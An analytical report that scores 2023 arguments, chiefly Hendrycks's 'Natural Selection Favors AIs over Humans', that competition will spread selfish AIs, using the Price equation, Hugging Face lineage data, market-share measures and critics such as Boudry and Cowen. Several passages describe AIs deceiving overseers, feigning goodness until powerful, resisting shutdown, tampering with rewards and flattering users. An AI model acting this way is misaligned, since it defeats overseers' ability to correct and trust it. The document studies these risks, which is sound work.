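# Which 2023 Claims About Natural Selection and AI Can Be Scored

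## The 2023 argument and how its claims are scored

Natural selection is the process by which traits that help their bearers multiply become more common over generations. Charles Darwin described it in plants and animals, and later writers applied it to languages, firms and ideas. In 2023 several researchers applied it to artificial intelligence, warning that competing companies and armies would copy whichever AI systems gave them an advantage, and that the systems that spread this way would tend to displace people, deceive them and hold on to power.

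Dan Hendrycks, a machine-learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety, made the case at greatest length in a paper called *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He posted the first version on 28 March 2023 and the fourth on 18 July. All quotations from the paper below come from the fourth version, which includes material he added after March, such as a remark that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made only after the paper first appeared. The quotations are therefore good evidence of what Hendrycks thought by July, but weaker evidence of what he foresaw in March.

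To score his claims three and a half years later, we first have to sort them, because the wording often doesn't specify what would count as being right.

### The argument step by step

Hendrycks starts from the point that natural selection does not require biology. Darwin worked out the theory decades before anyone understood the role of DNA. One of Hendrycks's examples is the web browser. Internet Explorer lost its users to Google's Chrome, which had features they liked, and Microsoft now builds its own browser, Edge, on the technology underneath Chrome. Browsers don't reproduce, but Chrome's design spread because users preferred it and rivals imitated it.

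What the process does need is a set of three conditions, which Hendrycks takes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin:

- Variation: the individuals in a population differ.
- Retention: later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Together, these Lewontin conditions are enough for natural selection. In this debate, an AI system's "fitness" means only how widely people copy, use or imitate it compared with other systems, so a fit system may be a bad one.

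In an appendix, Hendrycks gives a stricter version, following the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. Individuals must vary in some trait Z. Z must correlate with how much information an individual leaves behind, partly *because* Z causes that success. The variation must also carry over to the next generation without a built-in bias in how individuals develop. The causal condition matters a good deal for scoring because if every popular chatbot happened to have a blue logo, blue logos would be common without anyone having selected for them.

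He rests the generality of all this on the Price equation, a formula from 1970 for how the average value of a trait changes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w·Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is the number of copies the individual leaves, and a bar marks an average. The covariance term measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The other term measures how far copies differ from their originals. In a made-up example, half the AI assistants on a market flatter their users. Developers make three exact copies of each flattering assistant and one of each plain-spoken one. The covariance is 0.5 and the average number of copies is 2, so the share of flatterers rises by 0.25, from 50 to 75 per cent.

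If the numbers were swapped, the plain-spoken assistants would spread instead. The conditions and the equation don't determine which trait will spread, so Hendrycks needs a further argument to show that selection favors selfishness. He first has to show that AI development meets the conditions.

On variation, Hendrycks thinks it more likely that many useful AI systems will spread and improve gradually, with armies, companies and private users each wanting their own kind, than that a single system will leap from harmless to all-powerful almost overnight, as some earlier writers had imagined. On retention, developers base new models on old ones, and even when they train a model from scratch they reuse the architectures, datasets and training environments that worked before. On fitness, customers adopt some systems more than others. Hendrycks lists usefulness among the traits that could help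 a system spread, along with merely appearing useful, being hard to switch off, and gaining influence over the people in charge.

Hendrycks then connects natural selection to selfishness, which he defines broadly as any behaviour that spreads an AI's information at others' expense, with or without intent. Most of his evidence comes from animals. Male lions kill cubs that other males have fathered, and so leave more cubs of their own. Cuckoos trick other birds into raising their young. He answers the objection that vampire bats share food and ants die for the colony by going through the mechanisms biologists use to explain such cases. Reciprocity is beneficial only while the other party has something to offer, and he expects humans to run out of things to offer. Kin selection makes animals help their relatives, and humans are more closely related to cows than to any AI. Group selection makes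 members of a group kind to one another and vicious to outsiders. He worries that each of these mechanisms would make AIs cooperate among themselves and leave people out.

In the last step of the argument, Hendrycks takes it as settled that selection will occur once the conditions hold, and considers how intense it will be. He says it will be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different AIs, and if companies or countries compete hard. Under intense selection, he argues, safety measures will break down and the most influential AIs will probably be selfish.

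Hendrycks's argument depends much more on the step from lions to software than on the conditions for natural selection. Dog breeding also involves variation, retention and differential fitness, and it produced domesticated animals such as spaniels. Selection is domestication when people control which systems get copied, so Hendrycks has to deny that this will be the normal case for AI. He does so by arguing that people's choices are themselves mostly a product of competition. Whether that reply holds up depends on facts as well as definitions.

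His conclusion is also conditional. He expects selfish AIs "by default", but thinks unprecedented coordination between companies and nations could remove the competition that drives the process. The strength of the conclusion varies too. When he lays out the structure of the argument, he writes that evolutionary forces "could" give the most influential AIs selfish tendencies, which hardly anything could refute. By the end he writes that AIs "will likely be selfish".

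### The other statements of 2023

Hendrycks repeated the argument twice within three months, for wider audiences. In *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, which TIME published on 31 May, Hendrycks (2023) asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lets an AI assistant draft emails, then run the inbox, then buy things from the company's bank account, until the executive's own role is nominal. He then gives Lewontin's conditions and his reasons for worry: selection makes AIs hard to control, tends to produce selfish behaviour, and will probably leave AIs with habits of self-preservation. The essay is blunter than the paper. He writes, "We will select against AIs that are easy to turn off," without saying "likely" or giving a date.

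In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, a long survey published in June, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) reduced the argument to two premises, that natural selection gives rise to selfish behaviour and that it may become a dominant force in AI development. They also made a claim about the present, which the bare argument lacks. They wrote that AI developers are "already selecting AIs with increasingly selfish traits", meaning systems that automate people's work and make people dependent on them. Readers could, at least in principle, check that claim when the survey appeared.

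Yoshua Bengio, who like Hinton has won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, took up the idea in a blog post on 22 May, *How Rogue AIs may Arise*. He cites Hendrycks and describes thousands or millions of researchers, engineers and hackers tinkering with code and prompts, keeping the more powerful variants and passing on the recipe. This process, he writes, "would likely favor more autonomous AI". That claim is narrower than Hendrycks's, since an autonomous system need not be selfish. Bengio discusses AIs bent on their own survival only as a conditional case, in which a system discovers how to tamper with its own reward and survival then becomes its main goal.

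Eight days after Bengio's post, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #8* summarised it without the hedge, changing "would likely favor" to "will encourage". It also changed autonomy to selfishness. Anyone scoring Bengio's claim should use his own sentence.

Hinton is the most famous person associated with the selection argument, but his views are the hardest to connect to it. MIT Sloan reported that in 2023 he thought stopping AI development might be rational but was unlikely to happen, partly because companies and countries compete. The selection argument starts from the same premise, but his reported view does not include its conclusion. In a lecture on 27 October, which the University of Toronto (2023) wrote up, he guessed that AIs "will take over" and that humanity was probably a passing stage in the evolution of intelligence, though he hoped he was wrong. One kind of mind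 could replace another in this way without any selection among AI systems. In the same lecture, *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) also suggested that digital intelligences, which did not evolve, may be less prone to human flaws such as religion and war, which points away from the selection argument.

A much closer match is a Noema article whose writer reports Hinton's view that survival of the fittest will cull competing superintelligences and favor the most aggressive. But the article seems to date from 2024, so it cannot count as a 2023 claim.

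### A different argument that also mentions evolution

People who worry about AI also often use human evolution as an analogy for the training of a single AI, which is easy to confuse with the first use. Bengio, for example, writes in his post that evolution gave animals rewards, such as pleasure and the avoidance of pain, as proxies for surviving and reproducing. Sometimes an animal gets the reward without serving that purpose, as a drug addict does. Similarly, an AI trained on a reward might seize control of the reward itself. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate its own brain and neglects to eat.

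That argument requires only one system and one training process, not rivals, a market or copying. A *selection claim*, by contrast, is a claim that AI systems with some trait will spread more than others in a population, so that the trait becomes more common. Hendrycks insists on this difference in an appendix, where he contrasts his view with one in which unreliable training causes the trouble, and complains that earlier writers relied on "fragile mechanisms instead of robust processes".

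When a laboratory catches a model cheating to raise its reward, the finding is evidence about training. It bears on a selection claim only if systems that cheat also spread more widely than systems that don't. This report therefore doesn't score the training analogy separately. But flaws in training are a *rival explanation* for several things that Hendrycks expected selection to produce, meaning that they would lead us to expect the same observations even without selection.

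### What makes a claim scorable

A claim is scorable if it contains an event or measure, a population, a date and a threshold, so that strangers who disagree about everything else would agree whether it came true. Many claims fall short of this, and they fall short in different ways. Here are three invented examples, all about the same trait:

- Scorable claim: "On 31 December 2026, at least five of the ten most widely used AI agents will ignore a shutdown command in more than 5 per cent of trials on the standard test published by a named institute."
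- Undated claim: "AI agents that resist shutdown will come to outnumber those that accept it."
- Unfalsifiable framing: "The AI agents we end up with will be the ones that their environment favoured."

If only three of the ten agents ignore the command that often, the scorable claim is false, and its author has to say so. The undated claim has a recognisable outcome, but its defenders can answer "not yet" whenever a critic points out that it hasn't happened, whether in 2026 or 2036. The framing fits either outcome, because whether stubborn or obedient agents spread, its defenders can say the environment favoured them.

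A quick way to tell an undated claim from a framing is to add a date. An undated claim can then fail, though it still needs an agreed test, as with "By 2030, AI agents that resist shutdown will outnumber those that accept it." A framing still can't fail, as with "By 2030, the AI agents we have will be the ones that their environment favoured." A framing can direct attention to things worth measuring, as Darwinian talk about browsers arguably does, but the results don't count in its favour.

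The classes apply to sentences, not authors, and a single page of Hendrycks's paper can contain more than one class. Almost no outcome can refute a claim that something "could" or "may" happen. A claim that something is "likely" is easier to score, but one miss doesn't refute it, so it is fairer to judge a batch of such claims together. If a forecast holds only "by default", someone has to check that the default applied. For example, if governments had abolished competition in AI in 2024, Hendrycks's forecasts would have stopped applying without being wrong.

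A statement counts as a claim only if it was made in earnest, not as part of a story. In TIME, Hendrycks wrote that companies which resist the trend towards automation "don't stand a chance", but that sentence is part of the story about the imaginary chief executive. In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in earnest that the concern for safety among employees at AI companies does not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures, so that statement counts as a claim.

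### How the 2023 texts express time

Hendrycks gives specific years for past events, such as Deep Blue's defeat of Garry Kasparov in 1997 and the rise in corporate investment in AI from $12.7 billion in 2015 to $93.5 billion in 2021. For future events, he uses phrases like "coming decades", "over time", "eventually" and "At some point". The table matches some of his time expressions to the claims they appear in and shows whether events up to the end of 2026 could count against each claim.

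| Expression in the paper | What Hendrycks attaches to it | Could it fail by the end of 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| "Has Been" | Competition eroding safety, with the fittest models having fewer and fewer safety properties | Yes, if the trend stopped or reversed |
| "over time" | Deceptive AIs becoming more common, because people are less likely to turn them off | Yes, if their share stayed flat or fell |
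| "In the coming years" | AIs that talk to people and persuade them possibly becoming profitable | Hardly, because he writes "could" |
| "within the next few decades or even sooner" | AIs more capable than humans in many ways | No |
| "eventually" | No contest left between humans and AIs in cognitive work | No |
| "At some point" | AIs being fitter than humans | No |

The closest thing to a deadline in the table is the next few decades, which Hendrycks reports as what many leading AI researchers expect, rather than as his own prediction. It concerns how capable AIs will be, not which of them will spread. He also mentions "the next several decades", but when advising people to avoid giving AIs rights for that long.

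The companion texts are no more specific about dates. The section on evolution in the *Overview* relies on "in the long run", "eventually" and "at some point". Bengio describes what the process would do but not when. So hardly any selection claim from 2023 has a date, and the central one, that the most influential AIs will be selfish, has none.

Hendrycks understandably gave no date. He was writing a warning, and someone who warns of a danger hopes that people will act to prevent it. A date would have added little to the case for research and regulation, and opponents could have used it against the argument once it passed. But without a date, readers can't tell whether the warning is on track or mistaken.

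Hendrycks writes that drastic change in a species takes thousands of years, whereas among AIs the same process "could take place over a year". In TIME, he compared AIs with fruit flies, in which scientists have seen meaningful evolution in fewer than ten generations, and said that AIs could evolve faster still. He hedged both claims with "could", but if selection among AIs works at anything like that pace, the period from early 2023 to the end of 2026 is long enough for its direction to show.

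### How undated claims are handled

Many undated claims can still be scored for direction because they describe a trend that was supposedly under way in 2023 or would follow directly, such as competition eroding safety or deceptive systems becoming more common. Scoring such a claim means comparing a measure that existed in or near 2023 with the same measure in 2026. If it stayed flat or moved the other way, that counts against the claim. The size of the change doesn't matter, since no one predicted it.

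Other claims predict an eventual outcome, such as AIs becoming fitter than humans or humanity becoming a second-class species. These claims have no date, so they cannot yet fail and are scored "open". They should not be marked down because people still run the economy in 2026. Since an uneventful year would not lower their score, an incident in 2026 that seems to foreshadow these outcomes should not raise it. The same rules apply to critics of the selection argument, including those whose reassurances have no date.

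A correct direction is also limited evidence for the argument, because it shows that the predicted outcome is on its way but not what is causing it. Hendrycks expected companies to hand more work to AI systems every year, but so did any economist who thought the systems would get cheaper and better.

Scoring these claims requires deciding which observations would have counted against each one, and Hendrycks, Bengio and Hinton did not decide that. The possible counter-evidence named in the following sections is a 2026 reconstruction of what the 2023 sentences most naturally rule out, and none of the three agreed to it. On some points, Hendrycks could fairly object that a particular measure isn't what he had in mind. A worse problem is that whoever picks a threshold in 2026 already knows roughly how things turned out, and can unintentionally choose one that gives the verdict they expected.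 A claim that fails a reconstructed test has failed on one reading of its words, and if it passes, its author doesn't get credit for a number that somebody else filled in afterwards.

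## The claim that natural selection applies to AI

Hendrycks writes in his conclusion that evolution by natural selection is "assured given basic conditions". He thinks the only open question is how intense the pressure will be, not whether "catastrophic risk factors will emerge at all". This combines the claim that AI development meets the Lewontin conditions, which is easy to check and true, with the claim that meeting them leads to danger. The Price equation supports only the claim about selection.

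### What the Price equation can and can't tell us

The equation splits the change in a trait's average into a selection term, which contains the covariance, and a transmission term, which captures differences between copies and their originals.

The earlier example of the flattering assistants assumed perfect copying, but developers often change a model when they build on it. Suppose they start with one deceptive model and one honest model, and make three copies of the deceptive one and one copy of the honest one, as in the assistants example. If they retrain one of the three deceptive copies to be honest, the next generation has two deceptive models out of four, so the deceptive share stays at half. The table compares this case with the two that assume perfect copying.

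| Case | Selection term | Transmission term | New deceptive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive model leaves 3 copies, honest model 1 | +0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Deceptive model leaves 1 copy, honest model 3 | −0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Deceptive model leaves 3 copies, but developers make one of them honest | +0.25 | −0.25 | 0.50 |

The equation is an accounting identity, true of any numbers we put in, so it fits all three cases without predicting any of them. To make a forecast, we would have to know which models people copy, why, and what they change in the process.

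The Lewontin conditions are also very easy to meet. Hendrycks counts retention as satisfied if each generation of AIs is "influenced by earlier generations in any way". His appendix lists ten things that evolve in this sense, including legal systems, musical genres and car designs. He doesn't expect car designs to displace us, because they aren't agents. He adds that political parties can't exist without people, and that many other evolving things don't compete with us much. So on his account, agency, independence and competition with humans make AI dangerous, and selection alone is not enough.

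The claim about the conditions is true, but Hendrycks took almost no risk in making it. It would have failed by the end of 2026 only if everyone had used the same unmodified system, developers had started from nothing each time, or all systems had been equally popular, and none of that was ever likely. Even Hendrycks's critics accept this part. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry (2025) goes through the three conditions with examples such as GPT, Claude and DeepSeek, and writes, "So far we agree."

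### Descent among published models

The best direct evidence comes from Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models for others to download and adapt. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) used a snapshot of its 1.86 million models to trace which models developers had made from others. They mostly analyzed fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data.

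One of the families begins with Granite 3.1, a language model from IBM, and has 147 members over five generations. Granite 3.1 has eighteen direct descendants, but only two of those have descendants of their own. So there is plenty of variation, and some models leave far more descendants than others.

To test for inheritance, Laufer and colleagues compared the models' metadata tags, such as licence, language and task. Models in the same family resembled each other more than random pairs did, and two models with the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent. If the changes were random copying errors, siblings would differ more from each other than from their parent, because each would have its own errors. Developers must therefore be changing models in similar directions. Licences drifted from restrictive to permissive, language support narrowed towards English,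 and documentation shrank by about half. The licence changed in about 15 per cent of the 320,065 parent-child links where Laufer and colleagues could compare it, and the task changed in 23 per cent.

These are all differences between a parent and its child, so they belong to the transmission term. Laufer and colleagues suggest that "environmental pressures" from the market and developers' habits cause the drift, which is plausible. But a trait can drift like this even if the models that have it leave no more descendants than other models do. The study is good evidence that published models evolve, but it doesn't show that selection changed these traits.

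It also conflicts with the stricter conditions in Hendrycks's appendix, which require variation to carry over without a built-in bias, because the bias on Hugging Face is large. Those conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, so selection may well be happening anyway, but a trait becoming more common is not enough to show it. The same problem will arise with any trait that spreads among AI systems, including deception.

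The study has other limits. A licence tag doesn't show whether a model deceives anyone. About 30 per cent of the derivative models have documentation labelled as automatically generated, so some of the similarity between siblings may come from developers using the same software. Laufer and colleagues could follow only the links that developers had recorded. For example, they had to treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as unrelated because Alibaba published each as a base model. The study also leaves out the most powerful commercial models, because their owners don't publish them.

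### Does human choice count as natural selection?

People decide which of these models to copy, which we would normally call artificial selection, as in dog breeding. Hendrycks drops the distinction in his appendix because he thinks competition determines most of what people choose. If someone selects an AI to make it more competitive, he thinks we can easily interpret that as natural selection, and on this view "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection". He also cites the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that artificial selection has no theoretical importance within biology.

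He also gives practical reasons. A developer who breeds selfishness out of a model may end up with a less successful model than someone who builds a more selfish one. Once people depend on a system, it may be too late to select against its traits, just as it is too late to switch off the internet and design a more secure one. He thinks anyone who considers only artificial selection has to argue that natural selection either won't occur or will be weak.

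In *The Selfish Machine?*, the academic article behind Boudry's essay, Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument, which they call a "semantic shift". They say he starts from a minimal sense that includes dog breeding, then reaches conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody is choosing. Blind selection produced lions and cuckoos, but not spaniels. They don't object to calling breeding "natural selection", which they regard as a verbal matter.

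To make the difference precise, they use "Darwinian spaces", a framework also from Godfrey-Smith. It places a population on several scales, including how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly success varies with small changes in a trait, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. The clearest cases of natural selection score high on all of them. Empires are a marginal case because some outgrow others but none has recognisable offspring. Most computer viruses are also marginal because they multiply but don't mutate.

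Boudry and Friederich argue that AI is far from a clear case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rival lineages, which biologists call horizontal transmission, and redesign systems in large leaps. Most importantly, they have some idea of what they want and select for it. Boudry and Friederich therefore make their own forecast, that AI will resemble a domesticated species.

The Hugging Face data support them on deliberate change, since random errors wouldn't push so many models the same way. The evidence on borrowing is thin. Laufer and colleagues found that merged models, which have two or more parents, were much rarer than other kinds of descendant, and left merged models out of the family comparison. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that every fine-tuned model has exactly one parent. But a company that copies a competitor's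 training method leaves no parent link, so there has probably been more borrowing than these trees show.

Boudry and Friederich are right on the logic, and the best evidence is that Hendrycks needs the distinction himself. In his main text he claims that natural selection "may be a dominant force in AI development", by which he means that competition may weaken people's safety measures. In his conclusion he treats it as unlikely that humans "will forever control which AIs are fittest". Neither statement makes sense if human choice under competition already counts as natural selection. By the definition in the appendix, natural selection was dominant in 2023, and no later event could have shown otherwise. It would count as natural selection whether a company withdrew a deceptive model because customers complained or kept it because it sold. The appendix passage is therefore an unfalsifiable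 framing, while the main text contains an undated claim that could turn out false.

Hendrycks still has a point about the breeder's lack of freedom. Boudry and Friederich themselves accept that a market can produce results that none of its participants intended. Breeders also can't select against traits they can't see, and Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous under breeders who didn't know how heredity worked. Darwin called the cases in between "unconscious selection", in which people keep their favourite animals and gradually change the breed without planning to. That seems to describe the AI market better than either lions or carefully planned breeding, because customers pick the assistants they find useful without anyone choosing the resulting population of assistants. The important questions are then which traits people notice and whether they reject them,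 and defining natural selection won't answer those.

### How to measure the intensity of selection

Hendrycks's claim about the intensity of selection is more useful because we can measure the three things he thinks intensity depends on: speed of adaptation, the number of varied AIs and the strength of competition. He doesn't propose measures, so the ones below are reconstructions.

We could measure speed of adaptation in generations per year, counting each new version that customers can switch to as a generation. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and followed it with GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3 Codex, 5.4 and 5.5 within 37 weeks. Anthropic released five successors to Claude Opus 4 in about a year. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, published the release dates in 2026.

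But people may keep using an old model after a new one is released. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026), a study of requests to hosted open models, found that Qwen2.5-72B stayed in visible use after Alibaba had released later Qwen models. The average age of the models in use, weighted by usage, would therefore measure turnover better than the number of releases. If that average falls, the population is turning over faster.

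A plain count is a misleading measure of the number of varied AIs, because most published models have few users. Economists handle the same problem with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares. Dividing 1 by this index gives an "effective number" of competitors. The effective number is 10 for ten equally popular models, but only about 1.2 if one of the ten has 90 per cent of the market. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) applies the index to model downloads, along with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality across all participants.

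The effective numbers for open models are small. In the study of hosted models, the leading model received 32 per cent of the requests among the model families shown, and the top two together received 57 per cent. Those two shares alone limit the effective number of models to about six at most. DeepSeek made both models, so the effective number of developers is three at most. Downloads are just as concentrated. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open language models, counted 153.6 million downloads of Qwen models in February 2026, against 71.2 million for eight other leading developers combined. The effective number among those nine developers is about two.

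Counting organisations would overstate the variety in AI. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, found about 9,700 organisations connected with AI in more than 13,000 public documents. Their map includes chip makers, investors and regulators. Also, a thousand companies that build on the same model add much less variety than a thousand separately designed models would.

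In the Price equation, selection changes a trait faster when the trait varies more across the population. If deceptive models are 5 per cent of the population instead of half, the same threefold advantage raises their share by about 9 percentage points in a generation rather than 25. Hendrycks makes the general point with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that the rate of adaptation is proportional to the variation. The relevant variation is in the trait itself, which could be the same in models from twenty companies yet differ a lot between two versions of one model. The effective number of developers is therefore only a stand-in until someone measures the trait.

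The natural measure of the strength of competition is how much business a developer loses when its models fall behind. Suppose a company's best model drops five points below the leader on some agreed index. Competition is strong if the company loses half its customers within six months, and weak if it loses almost none. This measure would fit Hendrycks's reasoning better than spending or the number of companies, since he thinks competition matters because anyone who holds back loses out.

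High scores on all of these measures would show that AI is a fast-moving and competitive industry, which is also true of smartphones. Hendrycks also claims that intense selection makes AIs more selfish. Someone could test this by checking whether AIs in markets with higher scores deceive people or resist shutdown more often than AIs in markets with lower scores.

### The forecast of many AIs

Hendrycks also forecast variation, writing that there "will likely be many useful AIs, as is the case now", rather than one that suddenly leaves the others behind. He gave no date, so a fair test is whether any developer had pulled so far ahead by the end of 2026 that its rivals could no longer catch up. The forecast would have looked bad if, for example, a later model had held the lead longer than GPT-4 did.

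None had done so in Epoch AI's 2026 data. Epoch combines many tests into one index of language models' abilities. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, topped that index for about a year. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, a news report on the same data, the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. The gains from one leader to the next also shrank, which fits Hendrycks's picture of gradual improvement.

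These figures count models rather than companies, so the total also rises when a company's new model outscores its own earlier one. OpenAI's scores on the index rose from 154.7 for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to 157.9 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March and 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April, so some of the 17 changes were probably from one OpenAI model to another. Other changes may be noise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, both released on 5 February 2026, differed by 0.3 points, far less than the uncertainty in either score. Neither problem supports the idea of a runaway winner, because no one is far ahead if the leaders are too close to rank.

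However, the leading group is small. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), which publishes a rival index, ranked Anthropic first among companies, OpenAI second and Meta third. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to fourteen.

Hendrycks was also right that people would adapt general models to their own needs, as the families on Hugging Face show. People kept adapting even models with few recent releases. *The ATOM Report* found that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma each still accounted for about 10 per cent of new derivative models.

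The forecast was right in direction. It deserves some credit, because Hendrycks published it in the month when GPT-4 began the longest lead on Epoch's index. But he was predicting that an existing situation would continue, and ordinary economics would lead us to expect the same, because several rich companies were using similar methods and hiring from the same pool of researchers. The result favours Hendrycks over people who expected one AI to leap ahead by 2026, but it gives very little support to the idea that selection will make AIs selfish. It also doesn't refute those who expect a sudden leap at some unspecified time, since that leap could still come.

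## The claim that the most influential AIs will be selfish

Whether this claim has come true depends mostly on what "selfish" means. Hendrycks writes that selfish behaviour comes "often at the expense of others". Read literally, "often" means that some selfish behaviour may harm no one. On that reading the claim is close to a tautology, because the AIs that spread furthest will be the ones whose behaviour helps them spread.

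The claim has more content in the broad sense of "selfish" used so far, in which someone else must lose out. In the narrow sense, an AI is selfish only if it deceives its users or overseers, resists shutdown or acquires resources without permission. Testers can check for all of these behaviors in a single system.

### What Hendrycks counts as selfish

Hendrycks gives a list of examples in his appendix, and few of them would also count in the narrow sense.

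| Hendrycks's example | Selfish in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|
| Pretending to be good until it is powerful enough to pursue its real goals | Yes |
| Saying "ouch!" or pleading "please don't turn me off!" | Borderline, since it may mislead people or put them off switching the AI off |
| Being charming, attractive or hilarious, or imitating a dead relative | No |
| Making it harder for users to stop, for example by removing controls | No, unless it misleads them |
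| Helping people build better AIs that they understand less well | No |
| Helping to create a company or system so complicated that only AIs can run it | No |
| Automating a task and leaving people jobless | No |
| Laying off thousands of workers as an AI manager | No, if its owners gave it that power |

Suppose a company buys an AI system to answer its phones. Callers find it friendly, the company lays off half its call-centre staff, and after a year nobody remembers how to run the phone line without it. The system never lies, and it stops when someone switches it off. It is still selfish in the broad sense, because it charms callers, replaces workers and makes the company dependent on it.

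The broad claim would have failed by the end of 2026 only if the most widely used AI systems replaced no paid work, won no affection and created no dependence. It's hard to see why anyone would have bought such systems. The claim was arguably already true in 2023, when Hendrycks cited Xiaoice, a chatbot that served single men in China as a digital girlfriend. He was right in the broad sense, but anyone who expected useful or likeable AI products to sell was also right.

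Evidence about shutdown can't refute the broad claim either. Hendrycks writes that selfishness doesn't always imply self-preservation, and gives the example of a worker bee that dies stinging an intruder. The bee is altruistic as an individual but selfish from what he calls the "information-centered view", because the relatives it saves carry much of the same information. By that reasoning, an AI would count as selfish whether it resisted shutdown or accepted replacement by a successor built from it.

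Hendrycks defines "selfish" broadly because he thinks AIs could harm us without malice, as the lancet liver fluke harms its hosts. This parasite makes an ant climb a blade of grass so that a grazing animal will eat them both. He notes that many of his examples are "not directly and solely caused by AIs", so developers can't remove them just by adjusting how they train a model. A society could well become dangerously dependent on AI systems that never deceive anyone.

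But in his introduction he writes that selfish AIs "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". This is a much stronger claim, and it's the one that makes his conclusion frightening. The phone system is selfish by the appendix's definition but not by the introduction's, because it cooperates perfectly, so a long list of charming, job-replacing products doesn't support the stronger claim.

The narrow claim could have turned out false. A fair test would check every widely used system in the same way for deception, resistance to shutdown and unauthorised acquisition, then compare the results with how fast each system gained or lost users. If the worse-behaved systems lost users to the better-behaved ones, that would count against Hendrycks's claim. As with the licences on Hugging Face, a finding that selfish behaviour had become more common would not be enough to support the claim.

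### Fitness convergence

Hendrycks also makes a more extreme version of the claim, about what AIs will value. People care about beauty, pleasure and their families as well as survival. He imagines AIs that can rewrite their own code, and so their own values. Some might make their own fitness the goal, and he thinks AIs that put anything else first would be "far more likely to be outcompeted". He calls the result "fitness convergence", in which competitive AIs all end up with fitness as their main goal and every other value disappears.

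Hendrycks gives no date for this claim, saying only that we "may see" such AIs emerge, so it stays open. It also depends on AIs being free to edit their values while competing with others that do the same.

The reasoning behind this claim has a gap, because natural selection doesn't have to produce animals that intend to maximise their fitness. As Hendrycks himself says, lions don't need that intention. They want food and mates, and those wants have served them well enough. He could reply that AIs, unlike lions, can edit their wants, but that ability doesn't mean editing them would help an AI compete. An AI that liked solving customers' problems might win as many customers as one that calculated how every answer affected its market share, and it might win more if customers found out about the other's motives.

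Hendrycks makes a similar point against earlier writers. He argues that an AI obsessed with making paperclips, a standard example in the field, would do badly among competitors without such obsessions, because taking an objective to extremes can reduce fitness. He could say that fitness itself is an exception, since an AI that aimed at fitness would drop any tactic that lost it customers. But such an AI would behave in public much like one that cared about its customers, and observers would struggle to tell the two apart.

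### Cowen's request for a model

The economist Tyler Cowen was one of the first to question Hendrycks's confidence. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, an April 2023 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, he called Hendrycks a serious person but complained that the paper had no formal model. Cowen admitted that many of his own papers were also strings of verbal arguments, but he thought this one needed a model because evolutionary biology and economics have many suitable ones and because Hendrycks's conclusions were so extreme.

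He wanted any such model to include two simple ideas:

- People will copy and recommend the AIs that please them, at least in the early days. Cowen pointed out that users already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. He also doubted that most of us want ruthless assistants, any more than we want ruthless employees.
- People can give AIs incentives, as an employer does with staff whose effort is hard to observe. Economists call this a principal-agent contract. If AIs don't mind risk, Cowen suggested, people might get the best possible result from them. If AIs dislike risk, they will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work, and if they shirk altogether, people may stop investing in them.

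Cowen found little of this in the paper. He was particularly unimpressed by its anecdotes about incentives, such as the one about a Paris dog that supposedly pushed children into the Seine to earn a steak for rescuing them. The July version keeps the dog anecdote and does not include the model.

Cowen thought the popularity of pleasing AIs counted against Hendrycks, but that depends on the definition of selfishness. Hendrycks lists being charming as a selfish behaviour, so the same fact also confirms the broad claim. His better reply is that an AI can please people without benefiting them. He argues that when people train an AI by rewarding correct answers, they really reward the answers they *think* are correct, and so may end up with a flatterer. Cowen's argument works only if people can usually tell whether an AI that pleases them also benefits them.

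Cowen also wrote that Hendrycks put the probability of doom above 80 per cent, and asked how well tested a model should be before someone in his position announced such a figure. As Cowen reports it, the figure has no date and no definition of doom, so it can't be scored. Even with both, the absence of doom by that date wouldn't refute it. Cowen finished by asking whether he could talk Hendrycks down to 79 per cent, but no observation by the end of 2026 could have distinguished between the two figures.

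### AIs that design their successors

Researchers have since built models of the kind Cowen asked for. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a future in which AI programs design the next generation of programs while people decide how much computing power each design gets. That allocation is a program's fitness. If y(t) lists how many copies of each program exist in generation t, the next generation is

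y(t+1) = Q F y(t)

F multiplies each program's numbers by its fitness. Q then distributes the results among new designs according to the probability that each parent program proposes each successor. The designs form a tree and never return to an earlier design, whereas in biology a mutation can reverse an earlier one.

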